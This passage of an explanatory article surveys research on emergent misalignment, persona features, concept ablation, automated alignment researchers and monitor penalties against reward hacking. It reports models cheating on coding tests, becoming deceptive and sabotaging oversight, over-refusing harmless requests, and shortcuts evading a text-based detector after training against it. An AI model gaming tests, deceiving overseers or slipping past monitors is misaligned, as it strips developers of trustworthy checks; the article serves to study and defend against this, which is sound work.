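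To find what had changed, the researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned behaviour, and compared their activations using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They selected 1,000 features that were more active after fine-tuning and steered the original model with each one. Ten of these features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", was normally active on the speech of morally questionable characters. Several others concerned sarcasm.

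Adding the toxic-persona direction made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. This suggests an explanation for why misbehaviour spread beyond car advice. A model learns from its training text to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Imitating a malicious character makes bad car advice more likely, so fine-tuning on such advice strengthens the imitation, which makes the character's other behaviour more likely too.

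However, steering could also make the model's answers incoherent. The researchers used the strongest steering that kept incoherent answers at or below 10%. That is acceptable in an experiment about causes, but few companies would release a chatbot that gave incoherent answers one time in ten. Ordinary retraining worked much better. After about 120 examples of secure code, a model that had become misaligned by learning to write insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. The same amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%. Some other kinds of misbehaviour didn't fully return to their original levels.

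The features were more useful as an early warning. The researchers mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions. Misaligned answers appeared only when at least 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was incorrect, but the toxic-persona feature was already much more active at 5%. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on real programming problems. That model scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, but other tests showed it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

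A developer who saw the feature's activation rise could inspect the data before any ordinary test failed. Checking every example would make the warning unnecessary, but that takes a lot of work for a large dataset. Wang and colleagues also found that subtly wrong advice, which is harder to spot, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

The researchers acknowledge that their conditions were favourable. They already knew what the bad behaviour was, had prompts that reliably produced it, and compared two models separated by a short period of training. A version of the search that didn't use those prompts still placed the toxic persona and three sarcasm features among the 100 features that had increased most, but someone would then have had to recognise that they were important.

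Unwanted optimisation may be difficult to detect from internal evidence. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) classified the features that changed most in several models and found that most had nothing obvious to do with alignment. Many concerned the structure of prompts and conversations. But the same meaningful groups appeared in every model. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became stronger, and features for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant became weaker. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts a persona direction before any misaligned model exists, then tests it against random directions. If such directions prove reliable, developers could monitor them from the first step of fine-tuning.

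### Removing a concept while the model learns

Another possibility is to stop training from using the unwanted concept at all. Casademunt and colleagues proposed this in 2025 under the name of concept ablation fine-tuning. If v is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the model's activations, the method replaces h during training with

h − (h · v)v.

Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (2, 1). Then h · v is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and subtracting 2v from h leaves (0.8, −0.6). The result has no component along v, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The model can still learn the task, but not by increasing its use of that direction.

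In the example of bad car advice, a model could fit the data by learning false facts about cars or by playing a malicious character. Removing the character's direction makes playing the character harder, so training should favour learning the false facts. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) similarly blocks sparse-autoencoder features during fine-tuning to prevent emergent misalignment. Its autoencoder comes from an earlier version of the model and stays fixed throughout.

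Unlike data filtering, this requires the developer to identify the unwanted concept but not the bad examples. However, training may produce another direction with the same effect, which a fixed autoencoder could miss if the model's representations changed a lot. An unwanted concept can also have good uses. A model that can't represent a manipulative character, for example, may be worse at warning users about one.

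### What automated researchers chose

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) compares some of these methods with ordinary training. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed 1,601 ways to reduce ten problems, including flattery, deception and reward hacking, in small open models. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one processor and could not copy answers from a stronger model.

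The agents were free to use the models' internals, and about 24% of their methods used activation steering. They combined safety training with edits to a direction that controls refusal to defend against jailbreaks. But most methods relied mainly on ordinary fine-tuning, and 95% of those targeting power-seeking trained the model directly on preferences between pairs of answers.

The researchers compared runs with and without steering for flattery only. They measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score each method closed. For example, improving from 60% to 70% on a test would close a quarter of the gap. They combined the results of several tests using a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve one test's score got zero overall.

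| What the agents could use | Best result |
|---|---|
| Anything, including steering | 26.4% |
| Fine-tuning, plus learning from a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
| Plain fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Plain fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |

The most successful method combined steering with training. It steered a copy of the model away from the flattery direction, then trained the original model to imitate that copy. This changed the original model's weights, so it no longer needed steering at run time.

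Learning from a copy accounts for most of the improvement over plain fine-tuning. Steering may account for much of the rest, but the unrestricted run could also use several other techniques that the restricted runs could not, and each row comes from a single run. When Chen and colleagues repeated runs in a related experiment, results varied by more than the six to nine points separating its conditions, so the 7.7-point gap between the first two rows could be due to chance. The comparison also used the tests that the agents were trying to improve on, not the held-out tests used to check whether a method generalised.

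The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's scores on tests of knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. This check could miss small losses and damage to abilities that they did not measure. A safety score is also a proxy, and strongly optimising it has side effects. In a further experiment on a 32-billion-weight model, the highest-scoring method scored more than twice as high as the best method they accepted, but the resulting model refused too many harmless requests.

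### Using a monitor's score in training

Developers can also subtract a monitor's score from the reward. Jiang and colleagues used

training reward = R − λψ,

where R is 1 if the code passes the visible tests and 0 if it fails, ψ is the monitor's suspicion on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An honest failure that raises no suspicion earns 0. With λ = 0.5, a shortcut that passes the tests and gets the maximum suspicion earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so cheating still pays better than failing honestly. With λ = 2, it earns −1.

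The experimental results matched this arithmetic. Without a penalty, 82–91% of passing programs cheated. A penalty of 0.5 left the figure at 81%, while penalties of 2 and 10 reduced it to 1–5%. Honest passes rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%, so the model didn't simply learn to give up. These results come from one small model and fairly short training.

The penalty may not have needed to come from activations, since one based only on simple features of the finished files left 1.2% of passing programs cheating. Changing the training task can also help. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that including easier problems reduced reward hacking both with and without a monitor. This makes sense, since a model has less reason to cheat on problems it can solve.

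Their experiments also confirm a general danger that training against an internal signal can make the signal unreliable without removing the unwanted behaviour.

The usual proposal is to keep some signals out of training and use them only for checking. One *HACKTRACE* experiment shows how this can help. Jiang and colleagues trained a model with a penalty from a detector that read only the text of its code. Cheating eventually returned to 46% of passing programs, and the text detector missed 339 of 344 shortcuts. An activation detector not used in this training still flagged 96% of them.

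Retraining a model until it passes a detector can make a pass weaker evidence that the model is good, even if developers never put the detector's output into a reward. Suppose the detector misses 10% of bad models and never flags a good one. If each retraining leaves the fault in place half the time, about 9% of the models that pass will be bad. If it leaves the fault in place 99% of the time, about 91% will be bad, because retraining rarely fixes the fault and the detector eventually misses it. Developers therefore need to respond to an alarm by looking for its cause, such as a faulty reward or a bad batch of data.
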